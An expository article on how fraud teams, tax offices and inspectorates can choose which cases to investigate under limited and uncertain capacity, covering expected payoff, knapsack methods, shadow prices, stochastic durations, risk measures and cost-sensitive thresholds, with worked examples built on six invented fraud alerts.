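# Allocating limited investigation capacity when payoffs are uncertain

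## More cases than investigators can handle

Allocating investigation capacity means deciding which cases a limited staff should look into when nobody knows beforehand which will be worth investigating. A bank's fraud team faces this problem every day. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online Fraud Detection Handbook, describes how a card payment reaches the team. The payment terminal checks the PIN and the available balance, and fixed rules then refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent. The bank authorises the rest, but its software scores each one for how suspicious it is, and payments with high scores become alerts. An investigator opens an alert, phones the cardholder and records the payment as genuine or fraudulent. This work is slow, so a team can check only a small number of alerts a day.

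The number of alerts a team can check depends on the company. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) worked with the payments firm Worldline and set the limit at 100 alerts a day because of cost and work organisation. About 0.2% of the transactions in their data were fraudulent, or roughly 100 in every 50,000. On a day with more than 50,000 transactions, even a perfect detection system would flag more frauds than the team could check. National payment systems are larger still. Brazil's instant-payment network, Pix, carried 5.94 billion transfers a month in 2025, and 0.0056% of them, or about 330,000 a month, ended in an accepted fraud claim, according to Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026) in *PixSim*, a simulator of that network.

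Many systems raise an alert whenever a case's score passes a fixed threshold, regardless of how many investigators are on duty. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes such a threshold for credit cards and notes that the growing number of cases can quickly exhaust the workforce. Someone then has to choose which alerts to investigate.

### Six cases

A task is a case that someone could investigate, inspect or treat. Capacity is the number of tasks, or hours of work, that the available staff can handle in a period. The payoff of a task is the gain from acting on it rather than leaving it alone, minus the cost of acting. Nobody knows the payoff in advance, so the team has to use the expected payoff, which is the average payoff given everything the team knows before it acts.

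The estimates usually come from a predictive model, a formula fitted to past cases with recorded outcomes. The model uses features of a new case, such as the time and place of a payment, to compute a score, which is often an estimated probability of fraud. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of cases with a score of 10% turn out to be fraud. A model can rank cases correctly by suspicion without being calibrated, but calibration matters when someone multiplies a score by a sum of money.

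Suppose that six alerts are waiting. All six are invented.

| Case | Probability of fraud | Amount at stake | Hours of work | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | €100 | 1 | €70 |
| B | 0.50 | €400 | 1 | €190 |
| C | 0.10 | €5,000 | 4 | €490 |
| D | 0.30 | €1,000 | 2 | €290 |
| E | 0.01 | €9,000 | 2 | €80 |
| F | 0.60 | €50 | 1 | €20 |

An investigation costs €10. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses this figure as an example of the cost of looking into a transaction and contacting the cardholder. If there is fraud, the investigation prevents the whole loss. The expected payoff is therefore the probability of fraud times the amount, minus €10. For C, that is 0.10 × €5,000 − €10 = €490.

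All six cases have a positive expected payoff, so a team with eleven free hours would check them all. Suppose instead that the team can check only two cases, regardless of how many hours they take. If it picks the two most likely frauds, A and F, its expected payoff is €90. If it picks the two cases with the highest expected payoffs, C and D, its expected payoff is €780, even though both are more likely to be genuine than fraudulent. Höppner and colleagues make the same point with a €1,000 payment that has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs €100 on average, while treating it as fraud costs €10.

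The example exaggerates the effect because its most likely frauds happen to be small, but the effect on real data is still large. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, trained a model on online card payments from the company Vesta, then ranked later transactions in two ways and flagged the top 1% of each ranking. Ranking by the model's score alone caught 18.8% of the fraudulent dollars, while ranking by score times amount caught 38.4%. However, the fraudulent share of all flagged dollars fell from 89% to 33%, because the second list contained many large genuine payments. Whether the second ranking is better overall depends on how much harm false alarms do, including the annoyance to customers whose purchases the bank questions.

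Wu found almost no gain on a second, synthetic data set, where the share of fraudulent dollars caught rose from 99.0% to 99.5%. The model separated fraud from genuine payments very well there, and capacity was hardly scarce. One per cent of the test transactions is about 5,600 alerts for 2,145 frauds in the synthetic data, compared with about 1,200 alerts for 4,064 frauds in the Vesta data. The order of the list matters most when the team cannot check every case worth checking.

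### What the team does not know

The table presents the probabilities, the amounts and the effect of an investigation as known. In practice, a team is unsure about at least five things, and addressing one often doesn't help with the others.

The outcome of each case is uncertain even when the probability is exactly right. If the six cases are independent, a team that checks C and D finds no fraud 63% of the time and loses €20. A team that checks A and F finds none only 8% of the time, so a manager who judges investigators by their hit rate will prefer A and F. The argument for choosing by expected payoff depends on repeating the choice many times. Over 250 such days, C and D bring in about €195,000, plus or minus about €25,000, compared with about €22,500 for A and F. An organisation that faces the choice only once, or that a single large loss could ruin, has reason to consider more than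 the average payoff.

The amount at stake may be unknown too. A card payment has a known amount, but blocking a stolen card can save the bank more than that because it also prevents the thief's next purchases. In other fields, there is no listed amount to start from. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of customer retention at a retail bank, predicts the sum at stake with a second model, whose predictions missed by $11,098 on average for clients who turned out to be true cases. The paper recommends using the estimates for ranking and broad grouping, but warns against treating them as precise for the very largest sums, which matter most in any list ordered by expected payoff. The table's formula still works when the amount is uncertain, with the average amount among true cases in place of the known amount.

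Capacity varies as well. *A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Baesens and colleagues, 2024) treats it as random, like the outcomes of the tasks, because neither the number of investigators available nor their productivity on a given day is certain when tasks are assigned. Its experiments use an assumed distribution, not one measured in a working team, with a median of 100 tasks and a capacity between 37 and 272 about two thirds of the time. Staffing also changes over longer periods. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to an official watchdog's figures in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026).

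The payoff also depends on how much of the loss an investigation prevents. The six-case example assumes that it prevents all of it, which is optimistic. A Pix transfer settles within seconds, and the paying bank cannot reverse it. Zeimarani and colleagues report that in 2025 the official recovery mechanism returned only 9% of the value in accepted fraud claims, mostly because the receiving account no longer held enough money. If each investigation in the example also saved only 9% of the amount, the expected payoff of C would drop from €490 to €35, and A, E and F would no longer be worth the €10 cost of investigating. How much is saved can depend mostly on when the analyst acts. A bank may hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and an analyst who refuses it within that window saves the full sum.

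Finally, the model's probabilities are estimates, and errors in them can lead the team to check the wrong cases even if the order of suspicion is correct. If a model's scores were the squares of the true probabilities (0.64 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.01 for C, 0.09 for D, and likewise for the other two), it would still rank the six cases correctly from most to least likely fraud. But the payoffs computed from its scores would put B and D on top, at €90 and €80, and C well behind at €40. The team would check B and D, with a true expected payoff of €480 instead of €780. Höppner and colleagues therefore assume calibrated probabilities in their decision rule. Wu does not assume that the scores in the Vesta experiment are calibrated, and so presents score times amount as a way to order alerts, without claiming that it minimises cost.

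Errors in estimating a probability matter most when the probability is small and the sum is large. An error of one percentage point changes F's expected payoff by 50 cents but E's by €90, which is more than E's entire expected payoff.

### The same problem outside banking

Tax offices face the same problem, but the sums at stake vary far more than they do between card payments. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025 and recommended $26.8 billion in additional tax, according to *Compliance presence*, a section of its annual statistics. It processed almost 162.8 million individual returns in the same year (IRS, 2026). The audits cover several years and many kinds of return, so dividing one number by the other does not give an audit rate, but returns far outnumber audits. Over the past decade the number of returns has risen while the resources for examining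 them have shrunk.

Within that total, the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026) reports that corporate income tax returns made up about 1.5% of the closed audits and about 45% of the recommended tax. This works out to roughly $1.6 million for each corporate audit and about $30,000 for each of the others. These averages alone don't justify moving every IRS examiner to corporations, because a corporate audit may take many times the hours of an audit by mail, and the next corporation on the list could yield much less than those the agency had already picked.

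The shortage is more severe in safety inspection. Gaulin (2026), in *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*, reports that the trade union federation AFL-CIO counted 1,651 federal and state inspectors for 12 million US workplaces. At that staffing level, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit each workplace it covers once. The payoff is injuries and deaths prevented, and an inspectorate needs a common scale for these before it can rank a chemical plant against a building site.

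In customer retention, a company can predict fairly well who is in danger of leaving, but it is less clear what it gains by acting on the prediction. In *Beyond Churn*, a team that reviewed the top 1% of the test set (1,497 clients) would find that 95.3% were true cases, and would reach 18.3% of all true cases. But some clients would stay without a call and others will leave despite one, so calling either kind wastes capacity. The same holds for a health programme whose nurses can ring only some of the patients who have missed a screening appointment. The patient at highest risk is the best one to ring only if the call changes what that patient does. For retention and health outreach, the effect of acting tends to be the hardest of the five quantities to estimate, whereas in a tax audit the hardest is more often the amount.

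The mathematics of this problem developed in operations research, the quantitative study of how to run military and commercial operations. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, asked how to divide a limited amount of effort between two related tasks. Ward (1957), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Limited Resources*, gave a version that could be solved with a series of standard linear programs. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that a technique from calculus, which in effect assigns a value to each unit of the scarce resource, also works when the possible actions are discrete, like cases on a list. Machine learning later added estimates of what each task is likely to yield. According to Vanderschueren and colleagues, who cite both Ward and Everett, a model in fraud detection, direct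 marketing or credit scoring usually predicts how likely each task is to succeed, and staff then work down the list from the most likely.

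## Choosing tasks when the odds are known

If every probability, amount and duration in the table of six cases is correct, the team has to choose, from the sets of cases it has time for, the one with the highest total expected payoff. Expected payoffs can be added even if the outcomes are linked, as when two alerts come from the same hacked shop and are probably both fraud or both genuine. Adding them goes wrong only if investigating one case changes what another is worth. For example, one phone call settles two alerts about the same stolen card, so the team should treat them as a single task.

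### Tasks of equal length

If all tasks take equally long, capacity is a number of tasks, k. The best selection is the k tasks with the highest expected payoffs, leaving out any whose expected payoff is negative. This is called top-k selection. Any other selection of k tasks can be improved (ties aside), because it includes a task worth less than one it leaves out, and swapping the two raises the total without using more capacity. For instance, a team with time for three cases expects €850 from C, D and A. Replacing A with B raises this to €970, and no further swap increases it.

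### Tasks of unequal length

In the table, C takes four hours and B takes one. Choosing among tasks of different lengths is called the knapsack problem. *Knapsack problems* (Cacchiani, Iori and colleagues, 2022) traces it back more than a century and quotes the mathematician George Dantzig's 1957 version, in which a hiker who will carry at most 70 pounds must decide what to pack. Here the items are cases, their weights are hours and the limit is the team's working time. If vᵢ is the expected payoff of case i, hᵢ its length and H the hours available, the team sets each xᵢ to 1 (investigate) or 0 (leave) to maximise the sum of vᵢxᵢ while keeping the sum of hᵢxᵢ at or below H.

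A natural rule is to sort the cases by payoff per hour, go down the list and take each case that still fits. B comes first at €190 an hour, followed by D at €145, C at €122.50, A at €70, E at €40 and F at €20. With four hours, the team takes B and D, skips C because it needs four hours by itself, and uses the last hour for A. The total of €550 is the best possible, compared with €490 for C alone. With five hours, the same rule adds F for a total of €570, but B and C together also take five hours and are worth €680.

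The rule fails only because cases are indivisible. Cacchiani and colleagues credit Dantzig's *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems* (1957) with the first study of the easier problem in which each xᵢ can be any fraction between 0 and 1. Sorting by payoff per hour solves that version exactly. The team takes whole cases until one no longer fits, then takes as much of that case as it has time for. With five hours, it takes B, D and half of C, for €725. This figure is a useful upper bound even if half an investigation is worthless in practice, since a team that can't split cases never does better than one that can.

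| Hours | Payoff-per-hour rule | Best selection | Upper bound with split cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €480 | €480 (B, D) | €480 |
| 4 | €550 | €550 (A, B, D) | €602.50 |
| 5 | €570 | €680 (B, C) | €725 |
| 6 | €630 | €780 (C, D) | €847.50 |
| 7 | €970 | €970 (B, C, D) | €970 |

The rule can do much worse than this. Suppose a team has 100 hours and two cases, one worth €200 that takes an hour and one worth €10,000 that takes all 100. The short case has the better ratio, so the team takes it and no longer has time for the other. *Packing a Knapsack of Unknown Capacity* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2013) describes the standard fix. The team first discards any case too long to fit on its own, then selects cases in order of payoff per hour until one doesn't fit. It then takes either the cases selected so far or that one case, whichever is worth more. This choice is worth at least half as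 much as the best selection, because the two options together are worth at least as much as the upper bound. With five hours, B and D are worth €480 and C is worth €490, so the team takes C. It has an hour left, and filling that with B happens to give the best selection.

By the same reasoning, the simple rule falls short of the best selection by less than the payoff of the first case that didn't fit. For a team that gets through 100 cases of similar size, the loss is about 1% at most, so the simple rule is good enough. A tax office that can open only six large audits a year has much more to gain from an exact solution.

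An exact solution is not hard to compute at this scale, although the knapsack problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. The standard method, dynamic programming, adds one case at a time to build a table of the best payoff for each amount of time. Each entry needs one comparison, between leaving the new case out and making room for it. For 1,000 cases and a team of 20 working 40 hours each, counted in minutes, this takes 48 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds. Specialised programs are much faster. *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems* (da Silva, de Queiroz and Schouery, 2026) notes that the best earlier program often spends most of its time sorting the items by ratio, since the best selection usually differs by only a few items from the one made by taking items in that order. The hard instances are artificial.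 In one benchmark of 3,240 problems designed to be difficult, 263 remained unsolved after two hours, and all of them had a capacity of 10 billion units, which in minutes would be about 19,000 years of one person's time.

These calculations pool the whole team's hours. If each case has to stay with one investigator, the team has several small knapsacks instead of one large one, and the problem gets harder. Two people with two hours each cannot take C, even though they have four hours between them.

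### The price of an hour

Another way to solve the problem is to set a minimum expected payoff per hour and approve only the cases that exceed it. The manager can then judge each case on its own, adjusting the minimum until the approved cases fill the available hours. In mathematics, this minimum is called a Lagrange multiplier.

*Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) states Everett's result for whole cases. If a selection maximises payoff minus the charge for time, no other selection that uses the same number of hours or fewer has a higher payoff. A selection with a higher payoff and no more hours would have no larger charge, so its payoff minus the charge would exceed the maximum.

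At €122.50 an hour, B has €67.50 left after the charge and D has €45. C breaks even, and the other three cases make a loss. The manager can therefore approve B and D, which take three hours, or B, C and D, which take seven. Each selection is the best for its number of hours, but no price leads to a selection that takes four, five or six hours. Everett calls the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one, but admits that it doesn't always find one.

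The price also measures the value of additional capacity. If cases can be split, every extra hour between three and seven goes to C and adds €122.50, so this is the shadow price of time for a team with four hours. If cases can't be split, going from three hours to four adds €70, and the next three hours add €130, €100 and €190. These four gains average €122.50, so the shadow price is a good guide to the value of a block of extra hours but not of the next hour alone. The payoffs in the table are already net of the €10 investigation cost, so a manager should compare the shadow price only with costs that the €10 doesn't cover.

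If the hours only have to balance over a longer period, the gaps between three and seven hours matter less. A team that gets a similar set of six cases every day could work three hours on three days and seven on the fourth, averaging four hours and €602.50 a day, which equals the upper bound. Brooks and Geoffrion make this point in terms of randomised plans, and argue that where such plans are acceptable, the planner should have written the problem to allow them from the start.

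When several resources are scarce, such as analysts' hours and forensic accountants' hours, each one gets its own price. The right combination of prices is then hard to find by trial and error, so Brooks and Geoffrion compute the next prices to try with a linear program built from the selections already tested. For a problem that is itself a linear program, the resulting prices are the "dual prices" that standard software reports with the solution.

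### When capacity is uncertain

So far the team has known how much time it has. To handle random capacity, Vanderschueren and colleagues let W be the number of tasks the team will complete and assume its distribution is known. The team works down an ordered list of tasks until it runs out of capacity. It reaches the task in place j only if W is at least j, which has probability wⱼ = P(W ≥ j). Each place on the list is like a worker who turns up with probability wⱼ, and each worker is no more likely to turn up than the one before.

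If rⱼ is the expected payoff of the task in place j, the expected payoff of the whole list is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ and so on. The problem is to match tasks to places one-to-one so that this sum is as large as possible. General algorithms exist for such assignment problems, but Vanderschueren and colleagues prove that sorting is enough here. The task with the highest expected payoff goes to the surest worker, the second-highest to the next surest, and so on.

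Their proof uses the same swap as before. Take two places i and j, with i earlier in the list, so that wᵢ ≥ wⱼ. Suppose the tasks are in order, so that rᵢ ≥ rⱼ. These two tasks contribute wᵢrᵢ + wⱼrⱼ. If they trade places, they contribute wᵢrⱼ + wⱼrᵢ. The first sum minus the second is

(wᵢ − wⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ),

which cannot be negative because neither factor is. Trading places therefore never helps. Any list that is out of order can be sorted by a series of such trades, none of which lowers the total, so the sorted list is optimal. Top-k selection is the special case in which W is certain to equal k, with weights of 1 for the first k places and 0 for the rest.

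For example, if the cases are equally long and the team completes one case with probability 0.4, two with probability 0.4 and three with probability 0.2, the weights are 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The order C, D, B then has an expected payoff of €490 + 0.6 × €290 + 0.2 × €190 = €702, compared with €462 for the reverse order.

Vanderschueren and colleagues also write the weights as 1 − F(j), where F(j) is the probability that W is at most j. For a whole-number W, that is the probability of completing more than j tasks, which shifts every weight by one place. In the example, the weights would become 0.6, 0.2 and 0, implying a 40% chance that the first task is left undone, even though the team is certain to finish it. The order of the tasks stays the same, but the expected payoff comes out at €352 instead of €702.

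When tasks are equally long, the team can sort its list without knowing the distribution of W, because the sorted list is best whatever capacity turns out to be. The distribution matters for estimating what the list is worth. Vanderschueren and colleagues also use it to train a model that concentrates on the positions in the list that the team is likely to reach. The formula assumes that capacity is unrelated to the tasks' outcomes. If a confirmed fraud takes longer to process than a false alarm, the team will run out of time sooner when its list starts with likely frauds.

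Uncertain capacity reduces the payoff more when tasks differ in length, because the best selection for a larger capacity may leave out tasks that were best for a smaller one. A team with four hours should check A, B and D, but a team with five should check B and C, so no single order is best for both. Disser and colleagues prove that some fixed order always yields at least half of what a team could achieve if it knew its hours in advance, however many hours it has. They also prove that no method can guarantee more than half in general, even if it adjusts the order along the way.

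Their order starts from payoff per hour but moves a case forward if it is worth more than all the shorter cases with a better ratio put together. This moves D ahead of B, because D is worth more, and C ahead of both, because C is worth €490 and B and D together are worth €480. The order is then C, D, B, A, E, F. A team that follows it and skips any case that doesn't fit gets the best possible selection for every whole number of hours from one to eleven, except four, where it gets €490 instead of €550. Skipping cases that don't fit is essential. Disser and colleagues cite earlier work by Megow and Mestre showing that if work ends at the first such case, there may be no fixed order that guarantees any constant share of the optimum.

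### When durations are uncertain

Before opening a case, an investigator often can't tell how long it will take. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, study how to choose tasks under this uncertainty. Each task has a known value and a random length. The lengths are independent, and the team knows their distributions but learns a task's actual length only by finishing it. The team works through tasks one at a time until the deadline, and a task that overruns the deadline earns nothing.

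The team can now gain by replanning after each task. An example from the paper, scaled here to a ten-hour day, has three jobs of equal value. Job 1 takes either two or six hours with equal probability, job 2 always takes eight, and job 3 takes four or nine with equal probability. A team that fixes the order 1, 2, 3 always finishes job 1 and finishes job 2 half the time, for an average of 1.5 jobs, and no fixed order does better. A team that replans also starts with job 1. If job 1 took two hours, the team does job 2, which takes exactly the remaining eight. If job 1 took six, job 2 no longer fits, so the team tries job 3, which fits half the time. The average is then 1.75 jobs.

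Dean and colleagues define the adaptivity gap as the largest possible ratio between the best result with replanning and the best result with a fixed order, and show that it is at least 1.25 and at most 4. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raise the lower bound to 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37, but the upper bound is still 4. So replanning can yield about 37% more than the best fixed order for some sets of tasks, but never more than four times as much.

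The upper limit on the gap comes from comparing a team that replans with a team that can split tasks. For this comparison, any task longer than the period counts as exactly one period long. Work stops at the first overrun, so the tasks a team attempts add up to at most two periods, one for the finished tasks and one for the task that overran. Dean and colleagues use this to prove that a team that replans can never earn more than a team that can split tasks and has twice the capacity. This argument limits the gap to about 4.57, and a refined version lowers the limit to 4.

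The fixed order behind the result is close to the payoff-per-hour rule. For each task, the planner multiplies the value by the chance that the task would fit into an empty period, then divides by the average length, again capped at one period. The team works in decreasing order of this ratio unless one task is worth so much that it should do only that one. The planner needs only two facts about each task's duration, not the full distribution. When durations follow an exponential distribution, a fixed order loses nothing. Dean and colleagues cite a proof by Derman and co-authors that sorting by value divided by average length is optimal in that case.

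These limits are for the worst case, and the gap may be much smaller for an ordinary caseload. Replanning also takes little effort for an analyst who can look at the list again after closing an alert. The gap matters more to an inspectorate that has to book site visits weeks ahead.

If the values of tasks are also random, Dean and colleagues note that the planner can use their averages, provided that the values are independent of each other and of the durations. Fraud cases could easily violate that condition, since real frauds may take longer to document than false alarms. Their model also requires the team to finish whatever it starts, which can matter far more than the choice between a fixed and a flexible order. Suppose that half the cases take no time, half take slightly more than a full day, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. A team that has to finish each case will close one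 on average before it gets stuck on a long one. A team that may drop a case as soon as it proves to be long can close half the list. When investigations vary widely in length, a rule about when to give up could therefore be worth more than a better order.

The limits also depend on what is lost when work runs past the deadline. In a harsher version of the problem, an overrun forfeits everything earned so far, as when a drone's battery dies before it can return with its samples. Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that the adaptivity gap then lies between 2 and 8.47. Checking the elapsed time once during the work can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of up to 1.69. An investigation team normally keeps the results of the cases it has closed, so the milder limits apply.

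Starting a task may also cost money whether or not it finishes in time. *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the advantage of replanning over a fixed plan then has no fixed limit. The advantage grows as the return on investment (value minus cost, divided by cost) of the least profitable task shrinks. A team with a fixed plan has to start tasks late in the day that will probably not finish, and if tasks cost nearly as much as they are worth, these failures can wipe out the profit from everything else. The danger is small in the six-case example, because even F returns €20 on a cost of €10, but it would be serious for audits that barely pay for themselves.

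The team can fix this without full replanning. Barak and colleagues keep the tasks in a fixed order and set a minimum remaining time for each, and the team skips a task if less time than that is left. This secures a constant share of what full replanning would earn. Just allowing the team to stop early doesn't secure that share, because the next task on the list may not be worth starting while a shorter one further down still is.

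### When the average is not enough

All of these methods maximise the expected payoff, so they rely on repetition to even out luck. The expected total payoff grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, grows only with the square root of that number if the tasks are independent. A single case like C has an expected payoff of €490 and a standard deviation of €1,500. A hundred independent cases like it have an expected payoff of €49,000 and a standard deviation of €15,000. With 10,000 cases, the standard deviation is about 3% of the expected payoff.

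Correlation undermines this. Suppose the outcomes of those hundred cases have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, perhaps because many stem from the same data breach. The expected payoff is still €49,000, but the standard deviation rises to about €49,500. Adding more cases of the same kind barely helps, because the standard deviation never drops below 97% of the expected payoff. A tax office that audits hundreds of users of a single avoidance scheme is in a similar position if one court ruling will decide all the cases.

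Whether the organisation should care about the risk depends on who bears it. A manager who looks at hit rates prefers A and F to a gamble like C. For the bank as a whole, though, investigating C is like insurance because it removes a 10% chance of losing €5,000. A cautious bank therefore has reason to check the cases that could cause the largest losses.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 99% level is the bank's average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes. If the bank checks nothing, the six cases cost it €1,200 on average. Checking C and D, the two with the highest expected payoffs, reduces this to €420, including the cost of the investigations. But E goes unchecked, and in the worst 1% of outcomes E is a fraud and the bank loses €9,330 on average. If the bank checks C and E instead, its average loss is €630, but its loss can never exceed €1,570. The bank gives up €210 on average to avoid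 the extreme loss. For a large bank that handles thousands of such alerts a day, this would be a waste of money. It could be sensible if the sums were in the millions, or if the bank were a small firm that couldn't survive losing €9,000.

The organisation can still maximise expected payoff while limiting CVaR. With a limit of €2,000, C and E are the only pair of cases that qualifies. A limit on variance, the square of the standard deviation, is simpler to compute. If the cases are independent, their variances add up just as their hours do, so the planner can subtract a penalty for variance from each case's score. If they are correlated, the variance each case adds depends on which others the team selects, and sorting cases by individual score no longer works. Variance also counts unexpectedly good results as risk, so it is a poor measure when a few rare, very large sums dominate.

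Some researchers choose the set of tasks most likely to reach a target, an approach that Dean and colleagues trace through several earlier papers. The best set depends on the target. If a team can check two of the six cases and needs a net payoff of at least €30, A and F have a 92% chance of reaching it, compared with 37% for C and D. If the team needs €300, A and F can never reach it, and the best choice is B and D, with a 65% chance. A target can therefore lead a team away from the cases with the highest expected payoffs. Finding the set most likely to reach a target is also intractable in general, as Dean and colleagues show, whereas maximising the expected payoff only requires replacing each uncertain payoff with its average.

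## How the costs of mistakes set the threshold

An alert threshold tests each case by itself instead of ranking it against others by expected payoff. Cost-sensitive classification, the branch of machine learning that deals with mistakes of unequal cost, provides a rule for setting that threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard account.

### From costs to a threshold

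Elkan starts with a cost matrix, a table of what each decision costs in each true state. For a payment of amount A and an investigation that costs c, Höppner and colleagues fill it in as follows.

| | Payment is genuine | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0 | A |
| Investigate it | c | c |

The bottom row shows the same cost twice because the investigator has to phone the cardholder either way. Like the six-case example, the table assumes that a check prevents the whole loss.

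The bank should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If the probability of fraud is p, leaving the payment alone costs pA on average and investigating it costs c. The bank should therefore investigate when p is greater than c/A. For a €1,000 transfer and a €10 check, the threshold is 1%, so the 10% chance of fraud in the earlier example is well above it.

The same steps work for any cost matrix. Let c₁₀ be the cost of acting on a negative case (here, a genuine payment) and c₀₀ the cost of leaving it alone. Let c₁₁ and c₀₁ be the corresponding costs for a positive case. Acting is cheaper when

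(1 − p)c₁₀ + pc₁₁ < (1 − p)c₀₀ + pc₀₁,

which rearranges to

p > (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / [(c₁₀ − c₀₀) + (c₀₁ − c₁₁)].

The first difference is the cost of a false alarm and the second is the cost of a miss, each measured against the right decision. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the default in most software. In the fraud table the costs are c and A − c, so the threshold is c/A.

Elkan requires both differences to be positive, since otherwise one decision is always best and there is nothing to predict. A payment of less than €10 breaks this condition, because checking it costs more than losing it. This is common. In a public set of European card payments that Höppner and colleagues use, a third of the frauds are for less than about €1.10.

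Elkan also warns against measuring the entries of the matrix from different baselines. The matrix supplied with a widely used German credit data set assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to turning away a good customer. The 1 is a missed profit, so on a consistent baseline a repaid loan should count as a gain of 1 and turning someone away should count as zero. This mistake doesn't change the decisions, since both versions recommend lending when the chance of default is below one in six, but it distorts any total computed from the matrix. Other baseline mistakes do change decisions. If a bank counts a caught fraud as a gain of A and a missed fraud as a loss of A, it counts the same money twice and sets its threshold at half the correct value.

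The matrix also depends on which action the bank takes. In Elkan's example, the bank refuses a payment outright. Refusing a fraud is worth $20, refusing a genuine customer costs $20, and approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the amount. The threshold is then 15% for a $100 payment and 3.8% for a $1,000 payment. It never falls below about 2%, because refusing a large genuine payment loses the bank a large fee. Case E, with €9,000 at stake and a 1% chance of fraud, would be worth investigating under the first matrix but not worth refusing under this one.

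### Thresholds when staff are limited

When a check costs €10, all six cases pass their thresholds, so the rule c/A doesn't help a team that can check only two of them choose which two.

| Case | Probability of fraud | Threshold c/A | Threshold with an hour priced at €200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 210% |
| B | 50% | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| C | 10% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| D | 30% | 1% | 21% |
| E | 1% | 0.11% | 2.3% |
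| F | 60% | 20% | 420% |

The matrix leaves out what else the investigator could have done with the time. The shadow price of an hour, λ, measures this, so a case that takes h hours really costs c + λh to investigate. With this cost in the bottom row of the matrix, the rule becomes

p > (c + λh) / A.

Suppose every case takes one hour and the team has two hours. At λ = €200, only C and D pass, and they also have the two highest expected payoffs. Any λ between €190 and €290 gives the same result. A and F have thresholds above 100%, so they would not be worth an hour of the team's time even if fraud were certain.

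The rule also works for cases of different lengths. It selects the same cases as the minimum payoff per hour described earlier, because p > (c + λh)/A exactly when the expected payoff exceeds λh.

A bank therefore can't work out its threshold from the cost of a phone call alone. On a quiet day λ is zero and the threshold is c/A, but on a busy day the threshold may be many times higher. A threshold that ignores λ can create far more work than staff can do. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compares several thresholds for a model that predicts which telephone customers will leave. On 1,409 test customers, the default threshold of 0.5 led to a total cost of $311,496, and the lowest-cost threshold, 0.04, reduced this to $59,300. But only 35% of the customers flagged at 0.04 left. Since about 27% of all customers leave, the company would have to contact roughly 1,050 of the 1,409, compared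 with about 290 at the default threshold. If it can call only 300, it needs to include a price for staff time in the threshold or rank customers to decide whom to call.

### Where costs can enter

A bank can train an ordinary model and account for the costs of mistakes only when it sets the threshold. It can also include them in training, either by changing how much each example counts or by changing what the model minimises.

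The simplest way to change the weight of examples is to change their mix. Elkan proves that multiplying the number of negative examples by t/(1 − t) makes a model's 0.5 threshold correspond to a true threshold t. For a threshold of 1%, this means keeping one genuine payment in 99. A score of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of 1%, so the bank has to convert the scores back to true probabilities before multiplying them by an amount.

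Elkan still recommends training on the original data and applying costs afterwards, at least for the two kinds of model the paper studies. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the mix of classes only changes its estimate of how common each class is. A decision tree, which sorts cases into groups by a series of questions, would choose much the same questions with either mix.

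When costs differ from case to case, each example can have its own weight. Ordinary training usually minimises cross-entropy, which charges −log(s) for a fraud with score s and −log(1 − s) for a genuine payment. The weighted version multiplies the charge for a fraud by its amount A and the charge for a genuine payment by c. For payments of amount A with true probability p, the best possible score is then

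Ap / [Ap + c(1 − p)].

The weighted score exceeds 0.5 when p is greater than c/(A + c), which is almost the correct threshold. The score already includes the costs, so applying c/A as well would count them twice. For example, a €1,000 transfer with a 0.5% chance of fraud isn't worth a €10 check. Its weighted score is about 33%, which is correctly below a threshold of 0.5 but would trigger an investigation if the threshold were c/A, or 1%.

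Höppner and colleagues go further and train the model to minimise the cost itself. If the score sᵢ is read as the probability that the bank investigates payment i, and yᵢ is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a genuine payment, the average expected cost of N payments is

AEC = (1/N) Σ [yᵢ(1 − sᵢ)Aᵢ + sᵢc].

They use this loss in two programs. One, cslogit, adapts logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The other, csboost, adapts gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and fits each new tree to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. To build the next tree, csboost needs to know how the loss changes with each payment's raw score, meaning the score before its conversion to a probability. Leaving out the constant 1/N, this gradient is

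gᵢ = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)(c − yᵢAᵢ).

The gradient is positive for a genuine payment or a fraud smaller than c, so training lowers the score. It is negative for a fraud larger than c, so training raises the score, more strongly for larger amounts. With a score of 10%, a genuine payment has a gradient of 0.9 and a €1,000 fraud has one of −89.1. One such fraud therefore balances 99 genuine payments, which matches the 1% threshold.

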